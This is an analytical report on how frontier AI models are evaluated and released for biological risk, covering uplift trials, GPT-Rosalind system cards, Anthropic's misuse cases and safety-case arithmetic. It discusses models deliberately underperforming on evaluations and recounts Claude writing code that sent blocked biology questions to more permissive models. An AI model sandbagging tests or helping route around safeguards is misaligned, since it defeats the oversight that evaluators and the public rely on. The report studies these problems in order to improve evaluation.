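The case about older models is the strongest. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of participants' conversations with the models. The models often gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method for joining them, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The incorrect advice fits Hong and colleagues' finding that people with AI were quicker to request materials for assembling DNA, but no quicker to request the right ones. Joe Torres, another senior author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times that models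 would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

But the transcripts can't show how many people would have succeeded with better advice, because someone who orders the right DNA still has to carry out the rest of the procedure. If last year's models outscored most virologists but were often wrong when a beginner asked for help with a routine procedure, their benchmark scores overstated how good their advice would be. That holds even if the trial understates what today's models can do.

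The claim about time has some support, because people with AI got further through the steps and might have finished more tasks with a few extra weeks. However, despite the AI group's lead at the intermediate steps, slightly fewer of its members than of the internet group succeeded at the DNA task. Extra time would also have helped the internet group.

The claim that people used the models poorly is about elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's best performance. The results of the computer tasks support it, because novices with AI often did worse than the models alone. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at growing cells. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a benefit from heavier use, but they give little reason to think that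 more prompting would have been enough.

Experts also disagree about how much protection inexperience provides. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that biosecurity experts rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how usually learned by doing. Based on their own laboratory experience and that of their SecureBio colleagues, they think the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The Boston-area results partly support them. Researchers had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, but 55% of the people with only the internet managed it. However, only nine of the 153 participants completed all the core tasks, even though the researchers had provided a fully equipped laboratory and made some of the work easier than usual. This may be because basic skills are hard to combine even when each is easy to learn.

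### What would settle the dispute

The most useful next trial would repeat the laboratory tasks with current models. If bad advice was the main obstacle, the AI group should do much better, especially at assembling DNA, where the older models made many mistakes. If the main obstacle was hands-on skill, better advice should make little difference to how many people finish.

The result could be easier to interpret with a third group that had no AI but could exchange written messages and photographs with an experienced biologist. If this group did no better than the internet group, written advice of any quality would be of limited use to novices, and even a perfect benchmark score would be weak evidence of uplift. If it did much better than the AI group, the problem would be the models' advice or the way they deliver it.

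To test the benchmarks themselves, researchers would also have to assign different models to different groups. Participants in the 2025 trial could switch between models, so the results can't show whether models with higher scores helped more. A trial that compared a weak, a middling and a strong model could show whether uplift rises with the score, as people assume when they use scores to judge readiness. Experienced biologists should take part too, since they are the customers for products like GPT-Rosalind and may be better at using the models' advice.

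Task difficulty needs as much thought as the choice of models. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, and consider their own tasks too easy. But if almost nobody can complete the tasks even with AI, a trial needs far more participants to detect a difference. By the method that Hong and colleagues used to plan their trial, detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% with 90% power would take about 350 people per group. If 30% of the internet group could succeed and AI doubled that to 60%, about 45 people per group would be enough.

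In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a repeat of the 2025 trial found a fivefold uplift. They presumably expected other barriers to hold back some of the added risk. The forecasters had overestimated the success rates of both groups in the original trial, and their figure is only a judgment, but it gives some idea of how much a single trial could change a decision about release.

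Reflection wrote in November 2026 that it was in the early stages of wet-lab trials for more capable models. Such trials are slow compared with how quickly companies release models. Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months after the last laboratory session, and by then the companies had released newer models than the ones the participants had used.

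## Release decisions on record, and what use afterwards has shown

Developers have released one model after another on the evidence they had, without waiting for better trials, and their system cards record most of that evidence. The card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which OpenAI released on 3 June 2026, is only ten pages long and almost entirely about biology, so readers can easily compare the evidence with the decision to release the model.

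### GPT-Rosalind-5.5

In the tests of usefulness that OpenAI reports, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did clearly better than GPT-5.5 on LifeSciBench and on real laboratory procedures, but its other gains were small. It scored 27.5% against 25.1% in medicinal chemistry, and 21.6% against 20.4% on long genomics analyses. The bigger difference on the genomics tasks was in cost, since the new model used about 31% fewer tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write, which customers usually pay for).

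OpenAI then gives six tests of risk. It also lists scores for GPT-5.5 Pro, which gets roughly ten times the computing budget.

| Risk test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Stated level of concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing errors in published protocols | 36.4% | 37.3% | 36.7% | None |
| Fixing errors in scientists' own protocols | 53.3% | 44.1% | 49.6% | None |
| Knowledge relevant to biological threats | 81.1% | 78.3% | 81.7% | None |
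| Virology troubleshooting | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.3% | None |
| Finding the protein that binds to a target | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50% |
| Designing DNA that a given protein will bind | 13.6% | 13.8% | 16.5% | 80% |

In its card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI writes that the model matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every test except virology, but the card's tables show it behind on three tests. Two of the gaps are trivial. The gap in DNA design is one design out of 550, if the model tried each prompt once.

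In the protein test, the model sees five very similar proteins, all designed to bind to the same spot on a target. Prediction software rated all five as likely to bind, but only one did in the laboratory. The model has to identify that one, using a computer and a web browser. OpenAI set the level of concern at 50% because errors compound over the steps of an experiment. It therefore expects a real change in what people can do only when each step succeeds fairly often.

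GPT-Rosalind-5.5 fell far below that level, even though it had four attempts at each task (the usual meaning of "pass@4", OpenAI's label for the score). But the score depends heavily on how OpenAI posed the question, and OpenAI did not tell the model that only one protein binds. Somebody who knew this and guessed at random would be right at least once in four tries about 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), which is above the level of concern. Somebody who didn't know it and flipped a coin for each protein would get the whole set right at least once in four tries about 12% of the time. If OpenAI required the exact set, the model did worse than coin flips, perhaps because it relied on the software and accepted too many of the candidates. The result is good evidence that the model could not do the task as posed, but weaker evidence of how far it was from being able to do it.

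The DNA test compares the model with a free and fairly simple design tool. Software scores both designs, and OpenAI would be concerned if the model won 80% of the time. The model won about 14% of the time, so someone who wanted such a sequence would usually do better with the free tool. This is close to a measure of uplift, because it compares the model with an existing alternative. The test doesn't cover an agent that runs the free tool for a user who couldn't run it themselves.

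OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, as it had GPT-5.5, and below Critical. The two low design scores fit the below-Critical rating, though OpenAI does not say which test supports which part of the rating. It gives no level of concern for the other four tests, so a reader can't tell what score on them would have changed the outcome.

The risk scores also don't explain why OpenAI vetted customers for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 but not for GPT-5.5, since the two models scored about the same on most of the tests. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help somebody make a weapon, but it refused fewer requests overall than GPT-5.5 and had no real-time blocking, so most of the protection had to come from vetting.

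Besides vetting and the remaining refusals, the safeguards plan includes monitoring and contract terms. Customers must limit access to staff with a legitimate need and guard against misuse by insiders. OpenAI monitors for misuse using automated classifiers, account and organisation signals and, where possible, specialist review. It can then question customers, or restrict or end their access. A harmful answer could reach a user before anyone reviewed it.

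OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, approved the plan and found that it sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The card reports no measurements of how well the plan works, such as a refusal rate for malicious requests, a test of whether an impostor could pass the vetting, or an estimate of how quickly reviewers notice misuse. The decision depended on controls that OpenAI describes but does not report testing, and the published scores cover only what the model can do. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the group judged correctly, though it may well have.

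### How access has widened since

OpenAI has changed who may apply several times.

| Date (2026) | Who could apply |
|---|---|
| 16 April | Qualified companies in the United States (first GPT-Rosalind model) |
| 29 May | Vetted biodefence developers and United States government partners |
| 3 June | Organisations outside the United States as well (GPT-Rosalind-5.5) |
| 11 September | Eligible organisations worldwide, as a regular product and no longer a preview |
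| 15 October | Academic laboratories, with sponsored access |
| 30 October | The same groups as before (GPT-Rosalind-6) |

The April and September dates come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), and Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026) reports the June change. The Russian technology site iXBT reports that an approved academic laboratory can get up to 30 seats free for up to a year (*OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind*, 2026).

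In six months, the product went from American companies to university groups, whose members often change with each academic year. That may be fine if the vetting works, but there is little public evidence on whether it does. Neither OpenAI's April announcement, updated in September, nor the June system card gives the number of organisations that applied, were turned away, or later lost access. OpenAI must have some of these figures by now, and they would be the most direct evidence of how trusted access works in practice.

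The April announcement contains evidence of benefit, including a comparison with people. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied unpublished RNA sequences and 57 earlier scores from human experts. OpenAI reports that the best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of the experts at predicting what a sequence does, and around the 84th percentile at generating new sequences.

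"Best of ten" matters here because the best of ten human entries drawn at random would land, on average, at about the 91st percentile (10/11). If OpenAI also chose the best submission after scoring all ten, its results are roughly what a typical expert from the group would get with ten tries. That is still useful to a laboratory that can test ten candidates, but it doesn't mean that the model is better than 95% of experts.

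OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6 with tighter limits on what it answers. The model refused 9.4% of OpenAI's questions about biological risk, up from the 1.8% that Infobae reports for its predecessor, version 5.5, but far below the share GPT-6 Astra refused. OpenAI did not widen eligibility this time. The model is not available in ChatGPT's ordinary chat window, and customers need separate approval to build it into their own software.

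The October results also show how much a scoring rule can matter. GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 78.3% of the risk questions correctly, just under the 80% that OpenAI treats as indicating High capability. Because a model may refuse questions it could answer, OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as correct, which came to 85.0%. With this adjustment the model passed the High level on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept the High rating. The adjusted score probably overstates what the model knows, since it may have refused some questions it would have got wrong, but in a risk rating it is better to overestimate capability than to underestimate it.

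The two cards are hard to compare. According to the contents list of the October card, OpenAI added four tests, including one on predicting how a protein will function, and dropped both of the June tests that had stated levels of concern. Nobody outside the company can therefore see whether the new model got closer to those levels. The genomics score for the older model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, has also changed, from the 21.6% OpenAI reported in June to the 16.7% Infobae reports in October.

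### Decisions about general models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 to the public in May 2025, so it could not rely on vetting users. Its *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 draws on uplift trials on written plans, red-teaming by experts, virology questions, tests of whether the models could get past DNA sellers' checks, and parts of LAB-Bench. OpenAI's card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 draws on fewer kinds of evidence. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the level of uplift that calls for ASL-3 protections, and released Opus 4 with those protections.

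Under this rule, doubt about whether Opus 4 was dangerous was enough to require extra protections. The trials were very small and many of the benchmarks were close to saturated, so the evidence could not have proved that the model was dangerous. If Anthropic had required proof, the same results would have led to no extra protections.

Anthropic later wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its tests had clearly placed Opus 4 well below the point where it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. This is consistent with the 2025 decision, which was about people with only basic training. But Anthropic adds that it can no longer give the same assurance for its current models.

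Anthropic supported several of its 2026 releases by comparing the new model with its other models. Its May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not push capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. Its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described that model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. The blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* adds that Opus 5 is weaker on biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. Anthropic judged that the smaller Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop biological weapons, but said this was uncertain.

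Such comparisons save a lot of work, but they can mislead unless the older model is already on sale to the same people with the same protections. Anthropic's most capable model in May was presumably Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected customers can use. If Opus 4.8 is less capable than that model, its abilities are not new, but they may still be unsafe to give to everyone. The comparison with Fable 5 has a similar problem. Fable 5's safeguards restrict a wide range of biology questions, so its release doesn't show that a model with the same abilities and looser restrictions would be safe.

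Anthropic's strongest models come in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology. Mythos is the restricted form. When Anthropic released the first pair, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June 2026, it reported notable uplift in biology but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for help with novel weapons.

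That judgement depends on what CB-2 means, and Anthropic had reworded it by May. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, CB-2 used to describe a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now describes a model that can stand in for world-leading specialists through the whole development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that made a competent team much faster could fit the old description and not the new one, so "below CB-2" now rules out less than it did before. There is no evidence that Anthropic changed the text to get a particular result.

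Anthropic judged the model to be below the CB-2 threshold but still restricted public use of Fable 5 on a wide range of dual-use questions, "out of an abundance of caution" in its words. As with Opus 4, the decision depended more on what the company could not rule out than on any score.

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a biology score that reflects how a product is set up. OpenAI's corrected figure of 59.2% was Astra's score on World-Class Bio, SecureBio's test of very specialised knowledge. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 68%, more likely because the test conditions differed or Astra refused more than because Astra knows less. OpenAI's own questions about biological risk allow a cleaner comparison between Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6, which have the same weights. Astra got 63.3% right and GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3%, Infobae reports, with refusals earning no credit. The 15-point gap therefore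 probably comes from refusals, not from a difference in knowledge. Reading Astra's 63.3% as a sign of low risk would underestimate what the weights contain, which matters if someone gets around the refusals or steals the weights.

OpenAI's High rating does not capture this difference, since the company gives it to its flagships and to GPT-Rosalind-6 alike.

### Five cases from Anthropic

A release decision is partly a prediction about how people will use a model, and monitoring can show some of that use. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which researchers had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. To its knowledge, no company had published such evidence before. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

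| The work | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|
| A grant application for research that would alter a virus | Blocked the requests, though Claude later helped to edit related documents |
| Several weeks of planning experiments on an animal virus | Blocked such work on stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones |
| A grant application about how some viruses escape the immune system | Allowed it, and Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour |
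| A collection of venom molecules, and software to improve them | Mostly allowed it |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Mostly allowed it |

Anthropic does not claim that any of these people meant harm. They were working scientists, and much of the work had a plausible medical purpose. The venom project was looking for painkillers, among other things, and the second grant application was about weakening a virus. Anthropic was worried by the combination of subject, institution and secrecy. In the toxin case, for example, the researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions of certain proteins vague in progress reports. The users were also in places where Anthropic does not offer its models, and had hidden their location.

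In both toxin cases, Anthropic says the reason for the bans was evasion of regional limits. Hiding a location breaks Anthropic's rules regardless of the research involved, so the bans are not evidence that Anthropic had established a biological danger.

News reports tended to be starker. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* refers to "potential plots", but also quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calling the situation "incredibly nuanced". CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports the company as saying that the cases "provide evidence of capability", but in the original, Anthropic used those words about evaluations.

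The cases are better evidence about the safeguards than about the scientists. Anthropic's classifiers (automated filters that check each exchange) mostly blocked what they were designed to block. In the second case, they limited the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis, ideas and study design. Anthropic could not see what happened in the laboratory, so it based that estimate partly on what it knows about the models. The estimate also depends on the older models staying weak compared with what a determined user needs. A developer that keeps selling old models needs to consider that their protections were based on an earlier judgement of risk.

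The toxin projects got through because the classifier was not designed to block them. Anthropic built it to stop novices from getting information about known weapons that could kill on a large scale, and these users were experts working on new molecules. The classifier did not fail by that standard, so it would also have scored well on a refusal test based on the same standard. This is a reason to ask what kind of user a refusal test is designed for.

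The request in the first case had come through a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers, some of them at military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days and changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator had presented the job as a fix for over-refusal. A model that refuses dangerous biology questions can therefore still help build software that sends them to models that will answer.

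Anthropic concludes that filters can't reliably detect intent in highly technical dual-use work, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities. The first conclusion is convincing, because the same paragraph about a toxin can help someone develop a painkiller or a poison, and reading the text more accurately wouldn't reveal which one they intend.

The second half needs more support. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that drug companies already have protocols for handling dangerous material that AI companies can build on, according to The Irish Times. This is sensible for the companies he has in mind, but the researcher in Anthropic's second case also worked in a credible institutional setting. Vetting would have excluded that person because of the country or the hidden identity. It would do less about a scientist with good credentials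 in an approved country who had bad intentions or did not know a programme's real purpose. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, where thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

Vetting has one clear advantage over filters, which judge one exchange at a time. A developer that knows its customer can ask why a vaccine company is suddenly interested in something unrelated to vaccines. OpenAI describes this kind of check for GPT-Rosalind, but how often it works is unknown.

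Anthropic also found that releasing a model can spread its abilities to other models, where closing accounts can't remove them. Other developers used fake accounts to send Claude huge numbers of requests, then trained their own models on the answers, which is called distillation. In Anthropic's experiments, distilled models could gain dangerous abilities, including biological ones, even when few of the copied exchanges were about biology. The original model's safeguards don't carry over. If this is right, a public chat model has some of the same problem as published weights, though copying through answers is slower and less complete. Anthropic ran the experiments itself and has a commercial interest in stopping distillation.

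### What the record leaves out

Let M be the number of times people misused a model, d the share that the developer detects, and r the share of those that it publishes. The number that the public sees is:

Published cases = M × d × r

Anthropic published five cases of biological misuse. The actual total would be ten if it detected and published half of all misuse, or 500 if it detected one case in ten and published one in ten of those. The five cases don't show which total is closer, because nobody outside the company knows what share of misuse it detects or what share of detected cases it publishes, and even Anthropic can only guess at the share it detects. A larger number of published cases next year could mean more misuse, better detection or greater openness.

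Detection probably works least well on sophisticated malicious users. Anthropic notes that open statements of harmful intent usually point to an unsophisticated user, since others can make their requests look like ordinary research. Some misuse comes to light in other ways. According to The Irish Times, a University of Cambridge study in July described how Boko Haram militants had used several chat models, including ChatGPT and Claude, for work that included designing explosive devices. These weapons were conventional, not biological, but the case shows that violent groups do try these products.

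Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those with enough detail to study, but it has given no comparable count for biology. The nearest figure is the roughly 35 research efforts it found in 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions. Most were ordinary civilian science. Anthropic does not say how many of the 35 it found worrying, and it looked only at institutions it already had reasons to watch, so the figure can't be turned into a rate for Claude's users as a whole.

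There is even less evidence on legitimate work that safeguards have stopped. The complaints from LatchBio and Patrick Boyle are public, but no developer has reported how many scientists gave up on a project or moved to another model after a refusal. Anthropic's first case offers indirect evidence, because the platform's operator described academic customers as sensitive to Claude's blocks and built a way to send their questions to other models. Some of those customers may have been doing harmless work, and for them the safeguard did little except move that work to a model with weaker protections, where Anthropic could no longer see it.

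Monitoring also covers only the models that developers run themselves. A bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks argues that the decisive tools for altering viruses are specialised design models, which cost far less to build than Claude or GPT. People can run many of these models on their own machines, where no company sees the requests. If the bioengineer is right, the best-monitored models are not the ones that most need monitoring. However, if a novice used an agent to operate the design tools, the company running the agent would see some of that activity.

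A period without attacks does not prove that past releases were safe. Suppose that nobody carried out a biological attack with help from AI between May 2025, when Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections, and November 2026, a period of about a year and a half. When no events occur in *T* years, the upper limit on the yearly rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*T*, so this record would still be compatible with an underlying rate of two attacks a year.

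The record is also a poor way to tell a safe release from a harmful one. The next table assumes that, without AI, attacks would happen at random times, once every 20 years on average.

| Effect of AI on the rate of attacks | Average rate | Chance of no attack in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | One in 20 years | 93% |
| Doubles it | One in 10 years | 86% |
| Multiplies it by five | One in 4 years | 69% |

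The starting rate is only an illustration, but attacks by groups outside government are certainly rare. People who work on biological risk still point to Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo underground in 1995, and that attack used nerve gas, not a biological agent. With events this rare, 18 months without an attack are likely whether or not AI has raised the risk. A project started with a 2026 model might also take years to finish, so those 18 months mostly reflect older, weaker models.

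A period without attacks is evidence against the most extreme predictions. If AI had raised the rate to one attack a month, 18 months without any would be almost impossible. But the absence of attacks cannot support the much finer judgements that developers make, such as whether to extend a vetted product from drug companies to university laboratories.

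## What would make test results sufficient for a decision

Because a record without attacks is such weak evidence, developers have to base most of a release decision on tests. Ho and Berg found that low scores on biology tests were more informative than high ones. Simple arithmetic shows why, and what a developer would need besides a score.

### Low scores and high scores

In this hypothetical example, a model is dangerous if it would give real help to someone trying to cause severe harm if nothing blocked its answers. Before testing a new model, experts put the chance that it is dangerous at 20%. A dangerous model scores high on their biology test 95% of the time, because giving such help requires the knowledge the test covers. A harmless model scores high 70% of the time, because a model can answer the questions correctly without being able to guide someone through the work. The table applies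 these invented rates to 1,000 models.

| | High score | Low score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless models | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| Share that are dangerous | 25% | 4% | 20% |

A high score raises the probability of danger only from 20% to about 25%, which would hardly change anyone's decision. A low score cuts it to 4%, but even that may be too high for a public release without safeguards if the harm is an epidemic.

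A high score is weak evidence that a model is harmful because most harmless models get one too. If only 10% of harmless models did, a high score would raise the probability that a model is harmful to about 70%. Evaluators therefore need tests that a model can't pass on knowledge alone, and a laboratory trial comes closer to this than a list of questions.

### Did the test bring out the model's best?

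The 4% figure relies on the assumption that dangerous models rarely score low. This is true only if elicitation was strong and the models did not deliberately underperform.

Suppose poor elicitation reduces high scores, so that only 60% of dangerous models and 45% of harmless ones score high. A low score then lowers the probability that a model is dangerous only from 20% to about 15%. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a test result as the performance of one system under one procedure. The system includes its prompts, tools and safeguards, and the procedure includes the resources that evaluators use to get good answers. A change to any of these can change the score.

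There is good evidence that elicitation matters in biology. Chan and colleagues report that the software around a model can make a system more capable than the model alone. One example is CRISPR-GPT, a group of language-model agents that helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments. In another project, such software allowed a system to provide help that the underlying model would have restricted. Small faults can also matter, such as DeepSeek V3.2's tendency to stop early on the ABLE evaluation.

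Safeguards can also lower a score, as they probably did for GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* combines several biology tests into one index. Some newer models score lower on this index than older models from the same family because their developers added safeguards that block risky tasks.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to spot than a refusal because a wrong answer given on purpose looks like an ordinary mistake. It would also distort the results more, since it would lower the scores of dangerous models in particular. If half of the dangerous models in the table always hid their ability, 105 of them would score low instead of 10. A model with a low score would then have about a 30% probability of being dangerous, which is higher than if it had not been tested.

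The evidence on whether current models deliberately underperform in biology is ambiguous. Even models that refused almost nothing did worse on RAND's questions about risky projects, but those questions may simply have been harder. A better check would pair each risky question with a harmless one shown to be equally difficult. Evaluators could also train a copy of the model on a few correct answers. If its score then rose more than so few examples could explain, the model probably had the ability already.

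### Ten steps in a row

A person needs more than a good answer from an AI system to cause harm. Peppin and colleagues describe a chain of steps from an intention and an idea to the release of a tested organism, and they want evaluators to study the whole chain. In 2024 they knew of no empirical study that connected better access to information with the later steps.

Errors compound when a task is a chain of steps that must all succeed. If each of ten independent steps succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of finishing is about 35%, but at 50% per step it is only about 0.1%. A model that is right half the time could therefore look harmless, but the chance of finishing is much higher if people can repeat failed steps.

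| Chance that one attempt at a step succeeds | Whole project, one attempt per step | Up to three attempts per step | Up to five attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 26% | 73% |
| 20% | 0.00001% | 0.08% | 1.9% |

The last two columns assume that the person notices every failure and can try again. In a laboratory, another attempt may take weeks, and some mistakes become visible only at the end. The novices in the 2025 laboratory trial could repeat tasks as often as they liked, and most still failed. But an agent working on a computer can repeat a step in minutes, so a low score on a single attempt is much less reassuring about digital work.

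Human correction has a similar effect. If the model gets each step of a ten-step project right half the time and a person fixes half of its errors, each step succeeds 75% of the time and the whole project succeeds about 5.6% of the time. That is more than 50 times the model's success rate on its own, though the person may have fixed only simple mistakes.

How much one good answer adds depends on the other steps. If a person has a 50% chance of success at each of the ten steps, and AI makes one step certain, their chance of finishing rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%. A trained person might succeed 90% of the time at nine steps but only 5% of the time at the tenth. If AI makes the tenth step certain, their chance of finishing rises from about 2% to 39%. The AI's ability and benchmark score are the same in both cases, but it helps the trained person far more. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting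 uplift separately for different groups of users, which would help to show this difference.

### A safety case for one release

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Suppose a developer has a chat model that scores high on virology tests and wants to offer 200 vetted research institutes a version that refuses fewer requests. The table shows what the developer's safety case could contain.

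| Part of the case | What the developer would have to state or show | What a benchmark score contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | For the next year, the benefit to these institutes justifies the remaining risk of severe harm | Nothing |
| Users | Named staff at 200 institutes that have biosafety rules | Nothing |
| Threat | A trained insider who needs help with one hard step, or an outsider with a stolen login | Nothing |
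| Capability evidence | Question benchmarks and agent tests with the filters off, and a trial with trained biologists | A first warning if it is high, some reassurance if it is low |
| Safeguard tests | Refusal tests and red-teaming on the exact product, with its tools and settings | Nothing |
| Access controls | How many hired impostors got through the vetting | Nothing |
| Monitoring | How many planted suspicious conversations the reviewers caught, and how quickly | Nothing |
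| Remaining risk | An estimated range for how often somebody gets harmful help despite the safeguards, and how bad the result could be | One input, on how useful the help would be |
| Benefit | Time or experiments saved, compared with the public version of the model | Weak evidence that the model is useful |
| Conditions for withdrawal | Events that would narrow or end access, fixed before release | A reason to reopen the case if a new version scores higher |

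The score provides some of the evidence needed for four of the ten parts, but not enough for any of them. It can't provide evidence on safeguards because it averages performance on scientists' ordinary questions, which don't test what an attacker could obtain from the system in the worst case.

To estimate the remaining risk, suppose that ten people a year with harmful aims try to get access, that vetting stops 90% of them, and that monitoring stops 80% of the rest before they get anything useful. Then 0.2 people a year get through (10 × 0.1 × 0.2), or one every five years. The benchmark score isn't part of this calculation, but it helps indicate how much that person could do with the answers.

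The calculation also assumes that the ten people are alike. If one of them is a real scientist at an approved institute, vetting will not stop that person, and monitoring may work only half as well because the requests look like ordinary research. The expected number then rises to about 0.8 a year (9 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.6), four times the first estimate. Developers have published almost no data for estimating the real values, so testing vetting with impostors and monitoring with planted conversations would probably add more to this case than another question benchmark.

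The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers set their thresholds for ability instead of risk partly because ability is easier to measure. A safety case therefore needs rules for inferring risk from ability. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard under which companies disclose what each chemical or biological test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decision. OpenAI's card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 would not fully meet the last requirement, because it gave a level of concern for only two of six risk tests.

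*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies should commit in advance to the margins that trigger stronger measures, which leaves less room for motivated reasoning once the results are in. Choosing the margins still takes judgement, but a company that chooses them before testing can't adjust them to suit a model it wants to sell.

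### Finding out which safeguard worked

Many customers use a model through another company's product, and that company may add its own filter. The product's refusal rate then doesn't show whether the model's provider or the added filter was responsible for refusing dangerous requests. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) offers a way to separate the two.

For each request, let P be 1 if the provider refuses and 0 if it doesn't. Let D be 1 if the added filter blocks or changes an answer that reaches it, and 0 otherwise. Whether the product intervenes is then:

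I = P + (1 − P) × D

Mahato measures selectivity with Youden's J, counting every intervention, not only refusals. The formula above splits J exactly into a part due to the provider and a part due to the filter.

Mahato tested two models with three filters each, using 47 matched sets of prompts from RefusalBench. A combination of model and filter passed if it interfered with no more than 20% of ordinary LAB-Bench questions, allowing for sampling error, and its selectivity was reliably above zero. Two of the six combinations passed, both using Claude Opus 4.5.

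| Claude Opus 4.5 with | Risky prompts stopped or changed | Harmless prompts stopped or changed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added filter | 47 of 47 | 21 of 47 | 55.3 points |
| A filter based on wording | 47 of 47 | 21 of 47 | 55.3 points |
| Gemini as a filter | 47 of 47 | 23 of 47 | 51.1 points |

The filters added nothing to Opus's own safeguards, because Opus refused every risky prompt before either filter could act. The Gemini filter's two extra interventions were garbled replies, which Mahato counts against it. If Anthropic loosened Opus's refusals, a company relying on one of these filters would have no evidence that it could catch the risky prompts that Opus no longer refused. The results with Gemini 2.5 are not encouraging, since the same two filters improved its selectivity by only 6.4 and 2.1 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

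A second experiment used 104 new pairs of harmless and harmful requests. The provider refused 92 of the harmful requests but also 31 of the harmless ones (29.8%), so both combinations that had passed now exceeded the 20% limit. A laboratory can't fix this by relaxing its own settings, because an added filter can't undo the provider's refusals.

Mahato also tested whether AI graders could tell how much harmful content was left in an edited answer. When the graders scored all the criteria together, they identified the direction of a known change only 36–59% of the time, below the study's 90% threshold. Scoring one criterion at a time helped, but it did not show that the graders could judge how useful an answer would be to an attacker. Because SecureBio found useful information inside some refusals, a safety case would still need experts to read the answers.

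Mahato uses "uplift" to mean a change in benchmark results between two ways of accessing a model, so the method doesn't measure uplift in people. Mahato also doesn't claim that any safeguard reduced biological risk. The filters were simple examples, and an attempt to repeat the test with another provider failed because the chosen model was unavailable. The method is still useful because any developer could apply it to its own product.

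### A common standard for safeguards

Mahato's method works on one product at a time. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, is about making test results comparable between companies. It recommends that developers test safeguards on shared benchmarks and give results for each category of biological risk. Developers would also report how many harmless requests the safeguards block, how easily testers got past them, and how the model performed once they were bypassed.

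A breakdown of results by category would expose weaknesses such as the one topic on which the strictest models in BioTIER did badly. Measuring a model's performance after an attack gets past its safeguards also matters, because some of these attacks may make its answers worse.

Under two further recommendations, developers would specify how their safeguard requirements become stricter as uplift grows, even between two models in the same capability tier, and explain how they reassess safeguards after new findings. The first would address a gap in OpenAI's High rating, which covers models of quite different ability. The last two recommendations support trusted access for vetted researchers, with extra oversight wherever a developer relaxes the model's own restrictions.

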